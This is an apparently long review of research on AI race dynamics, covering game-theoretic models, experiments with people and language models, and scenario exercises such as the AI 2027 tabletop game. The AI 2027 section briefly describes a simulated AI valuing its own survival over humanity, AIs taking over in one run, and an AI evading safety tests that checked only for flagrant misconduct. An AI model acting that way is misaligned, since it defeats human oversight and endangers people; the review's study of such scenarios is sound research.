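Imitation depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of rival. Measured in prizes per W rounds, a safe developer gets 0.5 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids disaster gets 1.5 and 0.75. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safety does better only when 0.5 exceeds 2.25(1 − R), which requires R to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. This gives three zones:

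- **R below 33%.** Developers skip precautions and earn more as a group by doing so. Han and colleagues find that enforcing safety here would reduce welfare.
- **R from 33% to 78%.** Developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation spreads unsafe conduct. Regulation helps.
- **R above 78%.** Imitation spreads safe conduct anyway, so regulation adds little.

With five developers, the upper boundary rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from everyone else. The lower boundary stays at 33%.

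The chance f that an unsafe developer is found out hardly matters in a short race. With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, b = 4 and c = 1, raising f from 0 to 1 lowers the risk at which two safe developers prevail only from 77.5% to 76%. An unsafe developer that is found out loses its market income but still wins the prize. A regulator that could disqualify it from the prize would have much more influence.

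Exposure is decisive in a race so long that the prize hardly matters. With the same b and c, when f is zero, a developer that is always safe prevails over an unsafe one only if R is above 64%. When f is 50%, the safe developer prevails at any R. Han and colleagues warn that monitoring can go too far in such a race. When f is 50% and R is below 33%, developers would earn more as a group by taking risks, but imitation leads them to act safely.

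In these verdicts, welfare means only the developers' own earnings. Han and colleagues also study disasters that harm every developer in the race, but not disasters that harm the public. Safety rules would therefore not necessarily harm society when the risk is below the 33% boundary. If a technology could kill people outside the industry, there would be a case for regulating it at a much lower risk.

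### Pledges and unequal influence

A regulator that doesn't know which zone it is in could punish useful risk-taking. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose punishing only developers that break a promise. Before a race, two developers can promise each other to be safe, and the promise binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks it is slowed down, either by its partner, which is also set back by punishing it, or by an outside institution. A developer that never promised can take risks without punishment.

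In the simulations, pledges lead to more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone and avoid suppressing risk-taking where it is beneficial. The scheme resembles the pact that takes effect only when everyone signs, but it involves only two parties and assumes that somebody sees every violation. It also lets a developer honestly refuse to pledge, which is a serious weakness if a single unsafe developer could harm everyone.

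Later models vary who does the checking. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), which is about firms' technology choices, not AI safety, a third party runs the commitment and can reward compliance as well as punish violations. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers or regulators, so the chance of being found out depends on others' choices. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a model of users' trust, developers have robust incentives to be safe only if monitoring is affordable and penalties are meaningful.

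*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models networks in which a few influential developers have many connections and most have few. Each developer races against its neighbours and copies the successful ones. In short races, unsafe conduct is less common than when all developers are equally connected, and regulation still helps, but under a narrower range of conditions.

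Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some of the hubs permanently safe. A hub takes part in many races, so its total payoff is high and its neighbours tend to copy it, but it never copies them. In long races, one such hub among 1,000 developers usually makes the whole population safe, even when risk-taking counts as beneficial in the model. Short races require more of these hubs.

The simulations seem to favour approaching the best-connected company first, but the advantage of unequal networks almost vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of connections. Hubs, the developers with the most connections, are influential mainly because their payoffs are summed over more connections. The simulated populations also have at least 100 members, whereas five frontier companies that all compete with each other form a small network without hubs.

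*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models of this kind largely assume an arms race or a winner-take-all contest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares a four-strategy version with people's choices, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares it with language models' choices. The latter paper cautions that the frequency of a strategy in a population is not a prediction of individual decisions.

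### What the simulated parties know

Neither approach includes parties that are unsure what the others want. Gan's companies know the hazard and one another's payoffs, so none has a hidden type. Different beliefs could change the results considerably. Suppose one of the three companies puts the full-speed risk at 25% while the contest is as intense as in the 75% case. It would value a month's delay at about 1.7%, far below the 8.3% hurdle, and would push its research share to the limit. Gan doesn't analyse this case, but it follows from the figures for the other two cases.

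Developers in evolutionary models have no beliefs. Secrecy enters these models only as a chance of being found out, and even then a developer that copies its rival's last move always knows that move. A developer must also see a rival's strategy and its payoff before it can imitate it. AI companies publish some of their safety practices, but a company that was secretly cutting corners would hide the strategy that its rivals would need to see in order to copy it.

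*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds hidden action to the calibrated approach. In its model, two countries pause development, one of them six months behind the other. Either can resume in secret, and monitoring is costly. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project can catch up faster the later it starts. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later.

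As the time left to respond shrinks, deterring a secret project takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to the countries once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on both assumed payoffs and the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the countries still know each other's preferences. The common rule in the three-company model would need to last longer, 69 months, with computing power doubling every six months. That model leaves out the cost of making sure that nobody secretly used the growing surplus.

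## Experiments with people and with language models

Gan's simulated companies calculate their best choice, and the developers in Han's models copy whoever earns more. Real people may do neither, so researchers have offered similar payoffs to paid participants and, more recently, to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These experiments show how players respond to payoffs the researcher sets, but not how much a real company values winning or fears a disaster.

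### A race between two people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5. They also earned points each round.

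| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

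Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses that participants would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a participant's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The next table shows how the 338 participants in the main analysis behaved from the second round onwards. The last column gives the predictions that *Humans Are More Diverse* reports from an evolutionary model of the same race.

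| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Predicted unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

According to the model, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% should turn nearly universal racing into nearly universal caution, but people behaved almost identically at the two levels. Domingos and Han get a better fit by assuming that players imitate success much less reliably. Under the original assumption, a player almost always copies someone who has earned 50 points more, but under the best-fitting assumption, the chance is only 62%. They chose that value to fit the data, so the fit is not an independent test of the model.

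The difference between the 10% group and the others is also uncertain. Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results and recruited the three groups at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, neither of the higher maximums has a statistically significant effect.

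The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them takes a single unsafe step, that player wins the whole prize while running only one ninth of the maximum risk. The player's expected payoff is then 103 points if the maximum is 60% and 99 if it is 90%. Getting slightly ahead is therefore worth almost as much in the riskier race, and a rival who sees this has to take an unsafe step too to draw level.

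### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Domingos and Han searched 2,888 choices for other patterns. The clearest was copying. When a participant's own last move had been safe, the odds of choosing an unsafe move next were about 1.8 times as high if a rival's last move had been unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A participant who would otherwise choose an unsafe move half the time would then choose one 65% of the time.

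The effect is smaller in the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout the race. The coefficient is 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Neither regression shows that a rival's move caused the response, because earlier rounds influenced both players.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the participant's first-round choice. When the participant had just been unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead instead went with slightly more risk-taking.

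If AI companies copy each other in the same way, one company's visible breach of an agreement could quickly lead others to break it too. But the experiment left out most of what makes a shared safety measure difficult. An unsafe player endangered only its own earnings, so players had no safety reason to restrain a rival. Participants could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk, so nobody could cheat secretly. They also had no way to propose an agreement, so we can't tell whether the people who copied unsafe moves would have accepted one.

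### When one disaster hits everyone

Experiments on climate change come closer to a shared safety measure. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups would reach a joint target when everyone risked losing money if they missed it. Each of six players received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

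If each player pays an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Reaching the target together is therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Even then, nobody gains by paying when the others don't, because one player's €40 can't reach the target. The game at a 90% risk therefore resembles the assurance game described earlier.

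About half of the groups reached the target at a 90% risk, and most groups failed overall. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version with the same rules, and every group succeeded. The success rate of one set of groups is therefore a poor estimate of another set's success rate, and an even poorer guide to what five companies will do.

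### Which uncertainty breaks cooperation

Players in that game knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how much players knew about this amount. They divided 500 students into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15.

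The threshold was 150 chips in one treatment. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a known range after the players had contributed. Before contributing, players announced how much they intended to give, but they could give less.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
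| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second treatment had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. In the last three treatments, only one group out of thirty had any chance of escaping, and that chance was 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp difference between the second and third treatments. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. Because a disaster would cost the buyer €15, that reduction is worth €1.50, and the chip is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips, the chip lowers the risk by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75, less than the chip costs. The cost and the benefit are equal at a range of about 15.8 chips.

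All ten members benefit from the lower risk, so a group would do best to buy enough chips to be completely safe, even in the widest range. But each player counts only its own share of the benefit, as each company does in Gan's model, so wide uncertainty turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

An earlier study by the same pair, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that cooperation survived when players were unsure how bad the disaster would be but collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when they were uncertain about it, and worst when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was.

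That last condition is closest to frontier AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developers could lose control of it, and experts disagree on the probabilities. These results suggest that convincing companies a disaster would be terrible may achieve less than showing them where the danger begins. But research can't locate a sharp threshold if the hazard rises gradually with capability.

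An agreement can set its own sharp threshold even if nobody knows which model would be dangerous. A pact that ends as soon as one company leaves has such a threshold, but only if its members believe the others really would abandon it. That belief was the weak point in the earlier treaty example.

### Warnings, pledges and binding rules

Better science might narrow the uncertainty after cooperation has started to fail. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player could contribute up to $40 over ten rounds, and a group that missed its threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the other thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

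In the sixth round, ten of those thirty groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range did not restore cooperation. Groups given the narrower range contributed more and had fewer disasters, but Hurlstone and colleagues did not find the reduction in disasters statistically reliable. A warning about AI might have a similarly limited effect if it came after companies had spent years racing.

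Talking can help when the target is clear. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds, leaving them poorer than the other three, who paid nothing. Without communication, the richer players continued to pay much less. When players could announce their intentions twice during the remaining rounds, the richer players offered to make up the difference, the poorer players trusted them, and groups avoided disaster much more often. In another experiment, an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly increased the chance of reaching the final one, which gives some support to phased agreements.

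Even very limited communication may be enough to get groups to act against a shared risk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested this in groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, with a target that required the same average payment per player at every group size.

Players were free to break these announcements. *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration* instead used a binding rule, in which players proposed contributions to a joint project and the group's median proposal applied to everyone. Median contributions were almost always above 80% of the maximum and did not fall over time. In other experiments, with ordinary voluntary contributions, the average is no more than 50% of the maximum and usually declines, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

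The binding rule is attractive for the same reason as a pact that needs every signature, but nobody in the game could refuse to be bound. The 80% figure therefore measures how much people will give once they are all committed, not how many companies would sign.

Unlike in the hidden-information models, no player in the threshold experiments had private evidence to exaggerate or conceal. Barrett and Dannenberg told every player the same range, and Hurlstone and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same warning. If shared ignorance is enough to stop most groups from cooperating, private evidence could make cooperation even less likely, but it could also help if one player knew the threshold and the others trusted that player.

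### Language models in the same race

Experiments with language models are much cheaper than experiments with people, and a researcher can ask a model to play a particular company. *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Domingos, Han and ten others, tested seven commercial models in the same race: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two small versions of GPT-5 and its successors, and three fast versions of Gemini. Software calculated the payoffs and progress, so each model only had to choose between safe and unsafe development.

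A model can give a valid answer without understanding the game, so the study audited 685 answers to questions about the rules and the state of play. The audited model stated the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it gave the correct current state of the race only 37% of the time, the correct state after the next moves 22% of the time, and the correct expected payoffs 17% of the time.

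The audited model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. Larger and newer models may track the race far better, so the low scores don't show that Claude Opus 5 misunderstood it. The scores do show that testing whether a model knows the rules is not enough, because a simulated executive could describe a treaty accurately and still lose track of who had broken it.

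The same small model was sensitive to how the game was presented. Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61% when the prompt included a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, although the card added no new rules. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed. Most of the difference appeared in later rounds, as one changed move altered the situation both players faced next.

In another test, the researchers presented the race as eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The rate of unsafe choices differed by up to 34 percentage points between a story and a plain description of the game. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The model had also failed a comprehension test for this version, so its choices are better read as reactions to the prompt than as strategy.

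### Similar averages, different behaviour

Over the first five rounds, the seven commercial models' average rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people at 54%, but it behaved differently from round to round.

To explain the averages, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice from five facts, including the rival's last move, the gap between the players, and the maximum risk. The last column below gives the share of the predictions that came from the rival's last move.

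| | Unsafe choices | Weight of rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

People mostly reacted to what their rival had just done. GPT-5.4-nano hardly did, and none of the five facts predicted its choices well. Because the model's averages matched people's, a negotiator might use it in place of people to test whether one company's restraint would encourage another's, but would probably get the wrong answer.

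*Humans Are More Diverse* explains that the table misleadingly makes Claude Opus 5 look responsive to its rival. The model was unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10%, and in almost none when it was 90%. It was playing against a copy of itself that behaved the same way, so each copy's last move predicted the other's next one without necessarily influencing it.

This pattern fits the payoffs. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 10%, two players who are always unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always being safe. With a maximum of 90%, they expect only 7. Claude Opus 5 therefore chose the better joint outcome at both levels, much more consistently than people did.

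People also differed more from one another than runs of the same model did. The researchers grouped sequences of moves by similarity and found eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human participants, while every run of Claude Opus 5 followed one of two patterns and 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs followed one of three. A hundred runs of one model are therefore not equivalent to a sample of a hundred people.

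### Models as stand-ins for executives

The lack of variety matters for simulated negotiations. In the earlier five-company example, a cautious company needed much less confidence in each rival if the rivals were certain to make the same choice. If one language model plays all five companies, they will tend to make the same choice, so the simulation may make an agreement look much easier to reach than it is. Using a different model for each company would reduce this problem, but the outcome could then depend on which model played which company.

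In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 one-off decisions about dangers such as military escalation and election manipulation, each built on a standard game. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for both sides together 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. In one scenario, where a defence minister had to decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons, Claude accepted them and Grok chose to accelerate.

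The models' choices didn't consistently match the games' incentives either. GPT-5.2 chose the jointly best action in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas but in only 31% of the stag hunts, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. If an adviser changed an agreement so that restraint became an equilibrium, this model might cooperate less. Cobben and colleagues also found that changes to the games improved outcomes by up to 31%. Mediation worked best, though executives might respond to a mediator quite differently.

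Instructing a model to adopt a particular executive's personality can determine an experiment's result. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested this on seven models, including two from outside its main comparison, by describing the company's leader at six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe choices.

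If an adviser describes one company's chief executive as a risk-taker and another's as cautious, then runs the simulation to see which will sign, the model will probably have the risk-taker refuse. That result mostly repeats the adviser's assumption, and may exaggerate it. Rerunning the simulation with other descriptions that fit what is known about the executive would at least show how much the prediction depended on the description.

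Language models have had mixed success as substitutes for people in earlier research. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that one study used language models to reproduce the broad results of three out of four human experiments, but in the fourth the models were unrealistically accurate. In simulated markets, models reproduced the main differences between conditions but varied less in strategy than people did. Language models are therefore more useful for testing an exercise before people take part than for replacing them. For example, a test could find a rule that players could misread or exploit.

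### From paid participants to companies

Experiments with people are better evidence than experiments with language models, but the participants were mostly students and online volunteers. They played for a few pounds or euros, usually without knowing who the other players were. A chief executive has years of experience with the same few rivals, answers to a board and investors, and can ask for advice before deciding. Some of these differences could make cooperation easier, since a reputation for breaking agreements is damaging, but the size of the prize in AI could make it harder.

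Executives also decide on behalf of others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, 630 students played a version of Milinski's game, and in one of the three treatments elected representatives decided for their groups. Voters tended to elect selfish players, whose refusal to pay more led fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. A board may also prefer a chief executive who bargains hard. If so, ordinary participants would be more generous than the people who negotiate an AI agreement. In the experiment, however, the selfish representatives did not prevent cooperation.

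The comparisons between treatments are more likely to apply to companies than the success rates are. Barrett and Dannenberg's results don't imply that AI companies facing a known danger line would have an 80% chance of staying below it. But the payoffs clearly explain their finding that a vague threshold weakens cooperation, and separate experiments support it. An executive who counts only the company's own losses faces the same calculation as a student with a €1 chip. The finding that players copy a rival's unsafe moves has less support, because it comes from an unplanned analysis of one experiment.

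An experiment closer to the AI problem would give each player a different private estimate of a shared danger, reveal unsafe moves only after a delay, and offer a pact that takes effect once enough players sign. Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to their race. Researchers could run such an experiment with company managers as well as students, and compare how much each group responds to a shorter delay or a higher signature threshold.

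## Scenario exercises: playing out the choices of companies and states

In most of the experiments, participants chose from a short list of moves whose payoffs the researcher had fixed. In a scenario exercise, people or language models play the parties in a structured simulation. They can also bargain, threaten, leak secrets and invent moves of their own. Armed forces have long used such exercises, often called wargames, and several groups have now designed some about AI.

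### How an exercise keeps secrets

Suppose five players represent companies that are considering a speed limit. Before play starts, the organiser gives each player a private briefing. Company C's briefing says that its next model is three months from completion, while the others' briefings say that C's model is probably a year away. The briefings serve the same purpose as the types in Harsanyi's games.

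In the first round, all five companies publicly accept the limit, but C also hands the umpire a note ordering a secret training run. Each round, the umpire rolls a die and tells C's rivals about the run if it lands on one or two. On average, the rivals find out in the third round, and there is a 30% chance that the run stays secret for three rounds. If only a one causes a leak, the average rises to the sixth round and the chance to 58%. The umpire's rule therefore sets the detection lag, which determined whether restraint could last in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

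In an equilibrium model, the modeller fixes the payoffs in advance and calculates the result. An exercise usually gives the players goals but no table of payoffs, and they may play badly. For example, C could offer D early access to its new model in return for D's silence, and the umpire would have to decide during play what that was worth. An exercise can include moves that a modeller would have left out, but nobody can check its result by recalculating it, as they could with a model.

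### Three exercises on AI

The best-documented exercises are Intelligence Rising (a game about an AI race between states and companies), the AI Futures Project's exercise based on its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and RAND's "Day After AGI" series. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. The length given for the AI 2027 exercise comes from a player's comment on the online post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*.

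| | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise | RAND's exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the players represent | Typically four teams, from governments and AI companies | Individual leaders and groups, and the AI itself | Senior US national security officials |
| Runs | 43 in the facilitators' review | About 25 before *AI 2027* appeared | 52 in Girven's count |
| Length of a run | About four and a half hours | Six hours or more | Two hours |
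| Main public record | The facilitators' review | Accounts by players and organisers | A report on each of several scenarios |

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role play and gained stricter rules in 2019. Teams might represent the United States, China, Microsoft or Baidu, and all try to develop radically transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The three lead facilitators reviewed games played over nearly four years from September 2020.

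Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that technology companies in the game generally ended up racing, and that they stressed safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. Outsiders could hardly establish this difference at real companies, but a facilitator sees both the public statements and the private decisions. The racing is weaker evidence, because the game gives every team the goal of developing the technology and has no obvious place for a company that would rather nobody built it.

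In the exercises, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Most of the models in the earlier sections leave out this option, although it could affect whether a leader accepts an agreement. A company that expected an attack on its data centres might accept a speed limit it would otherwise refuse.

International agreements came up repeatedly too, as did the difficulty of making them robust. This suggests that players could often see the value of joint restraint but struggled to secure it. The games differed in their players and in how events unfolded, so the review doesn't give a success rate that a negotiator could apply to real companies.

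### The AI 2027 exercise

The version that the AI Futures Project described alongside *AI 2027* starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms any human programmer and China has stolen a copy. Steven Adler describes a run with about a dozen players and a facilitator from the project in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI, and other players played the US president, the president's chief of staff and the whole AI safety community.

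Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick one. The dice roll is close to Harsanyi's lottery, with the AI as a party whose type the others must work out. A later version, announced as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, starts in January 2028 and gives a company's leadership and its safety team separate roles, so the two can disagree about whether to slow down. Most game-theoretic models treat a company as a single decision-maker.

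Most runs end with superintelligence, according to the organisers. Cyberattacks happen in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few.

One participant played in two runs that differed in which government wanted a pause. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect in reality. It proposed an international pause, China agreed, and the players kept control of AI. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and it also considered American dominance of AI unacceptable. It failed to get a pause, and the AIs took over.

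The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race, though at some risk of losing control of its AI. China was therefore happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second run, China had little to offer a leading rival that didn't fear the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, although the run began only about nine months before superintelligence.

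The explanation makes sense, and it qualifies a result from the one-shot models. In Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" case, the leading state pauses willingly and the trailing state needs persuading. That result assumes that both states see the same danger. In the second run, the leader didn't, so it became the main obstacle. But two runs can't show that the choice of proposer caused the difference. Even if a pause had a 50% chance of success whoever proposed it, two runs would end differently half the time.

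### RAND's exercises

In RAND's exercises, the players are usually all on the same side. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that each scenario presents an acute crisis for American security that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that players in four separate runs acted as a committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response.

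This format examines uncertainty within one government. Players have to decide what they need to know about a crisis before they can act, and the reports base their recommendations on these discussions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) suggests better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, biological early warning systems and stronger counterintelligence, with "playbooks" for using them.

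A committee like this can show that officials lack the information to judge a rival's offer of restraint, but not whether the rival would keep its word, because no participant plays the rival and pursues its goals. The exercises therefore provide little evidence about when rivals slow down together, even though RAND has run many of them. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number in the hundreds, far above Girven's early count, and describes their purpose as preparing decision-makers.

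### A written scenario is a different thing

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a story about a successful slowdown as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it centres on a joint regulatory regime for AI. Thomas Larsen of the project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition to superintelligence should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

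The project calls its method scenario scrutiny. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposals improve the world. A proposal for joint inspections might sound reasonable until the writer has to explain who admits the inspectors, what they find and how a suspicious government responds.

Someone writing a scenario can have China sign whenever the plot requires it, whereas a player in an exercise can refuse. Adding detail can also make a story more convincing but less likely. For example, a plan that depends on ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, has only about a 35% chance of working.

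The authors give their plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. The estimates are judgements, like the risks in the project's August example of a safety-case regime, which Gan used to calibrate a model.

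*AI 2040* argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones, because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments can declare to each other. In Gan's model of a complete pause, by contrast, a secret project catches up faster the longer the pause lasts. The open projects in *AI 2040* are harder to catch because they keep advancing for years. The argument is weaker after about 2035, when the plan almost stops further gains in AI's abilities.

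Writing the plan out as a scenario makes it easier to see which parts critics disagree with, though it can't resolve the disagreements. Semafor reports that some reject the idea that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Others accept the danger but ask why governments with so much political will wouldn't pause for longer, or rely on restricting the chip supply. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review, finds most of the assumptions reasonable, but the reviewer is only about 70% confident that the result would be many AIs of similar strength rather than one dominant AI.

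### What a single run can establish

A single run can show that a move is possible and that a plan includes no response to it. In the run where China sought a pause, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, became far more important because a month of its production now made up a larger share of what was left. An agreement that shut down existing chips without limiting new ones could have the same effect.

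In the same run, the companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mostly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. An agreement that relied on those tests would have missed it too.

Exercises are also a good way to find out how teams misread each other. After play, the umpire can compare what each team believed about its rivals with the rivals' actual briefings and secret orders. Historians may wait decades for the same evidence about a real negotiation. If C raced because it mistook D's silence for cheating, the organisers can learn this in the debriefing and ask what would have reassured C.

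### Designers, players and repetition

Before anyone makes a move, the designers choose the starting date and the roles, and the umpire decides which plans work. A player who had taken part in two AI exercises commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wishing that the results depended less on quick decisions by a busy game master. A reader of AI Futures Project's *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* pointed out that the project's published summary said very little about the rules. Earlier exercises also helped shape *AI 2027*, so if players act out something like its plot, that doesn't independently confirm the forecast.

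The organisers have partial answers. They chose April 2027 because they considered it the last point in their scenario that was close to a robust prediction, and they encourage players to write their own variants. When a reader objected that a run had too few separate AIs, an organiser replied that the five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. That simplification is reasonable for a game, but the concentration of power was one of the organisers' own assumptions about the future. The exercise would be a stronger test if people who disagree with the organisers wrote the rules.

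Players may also not behave like the people they represent. Someone who gives up a day to play an AI crisis game probably takes the danger more seriously than the average executive does, and loses nothing when a simulated company goes bankrupt. RAND recruits policymakers and industry leaders, which suits its aim of preparing the people who might face a real crisis. But even experts can overlook strategies. When a reader suggested some that had never come up in the AI 2027 exercises, one of the scenario's authors agreed that they were plausible and said that the players may have lacked imagination. The fact that no player tried a move is therefore poor evidence that a real company wouldn't.

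Exercises are least suited to estimating how often something happens or what a single change would do. Suppose faster inspection raised the chance of a lasting pause from 30% to 60%. Organisers would need about 84 runs, 42 with each type of inspection, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. That is almost twice as many runs as in the Intelligence Rising review, and the players and umpires would have to be comparable throughout. Language models could make that many runs practical, but their choices vary much less than people's.

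Practitioners mostly reply that the exercises aren't meant for measurement. The developers of Intelligence Rising say that role play can clarify plausible futures, identify critical decisions and educate the players. They also cite role play's good forecasting record, though it comes from other fields, such as business and politics. The educational claim is easier to test, and the developers have evaluated the game's effect on participants. But a player may learn more about AI races and still be wrong about what a particular company would do.

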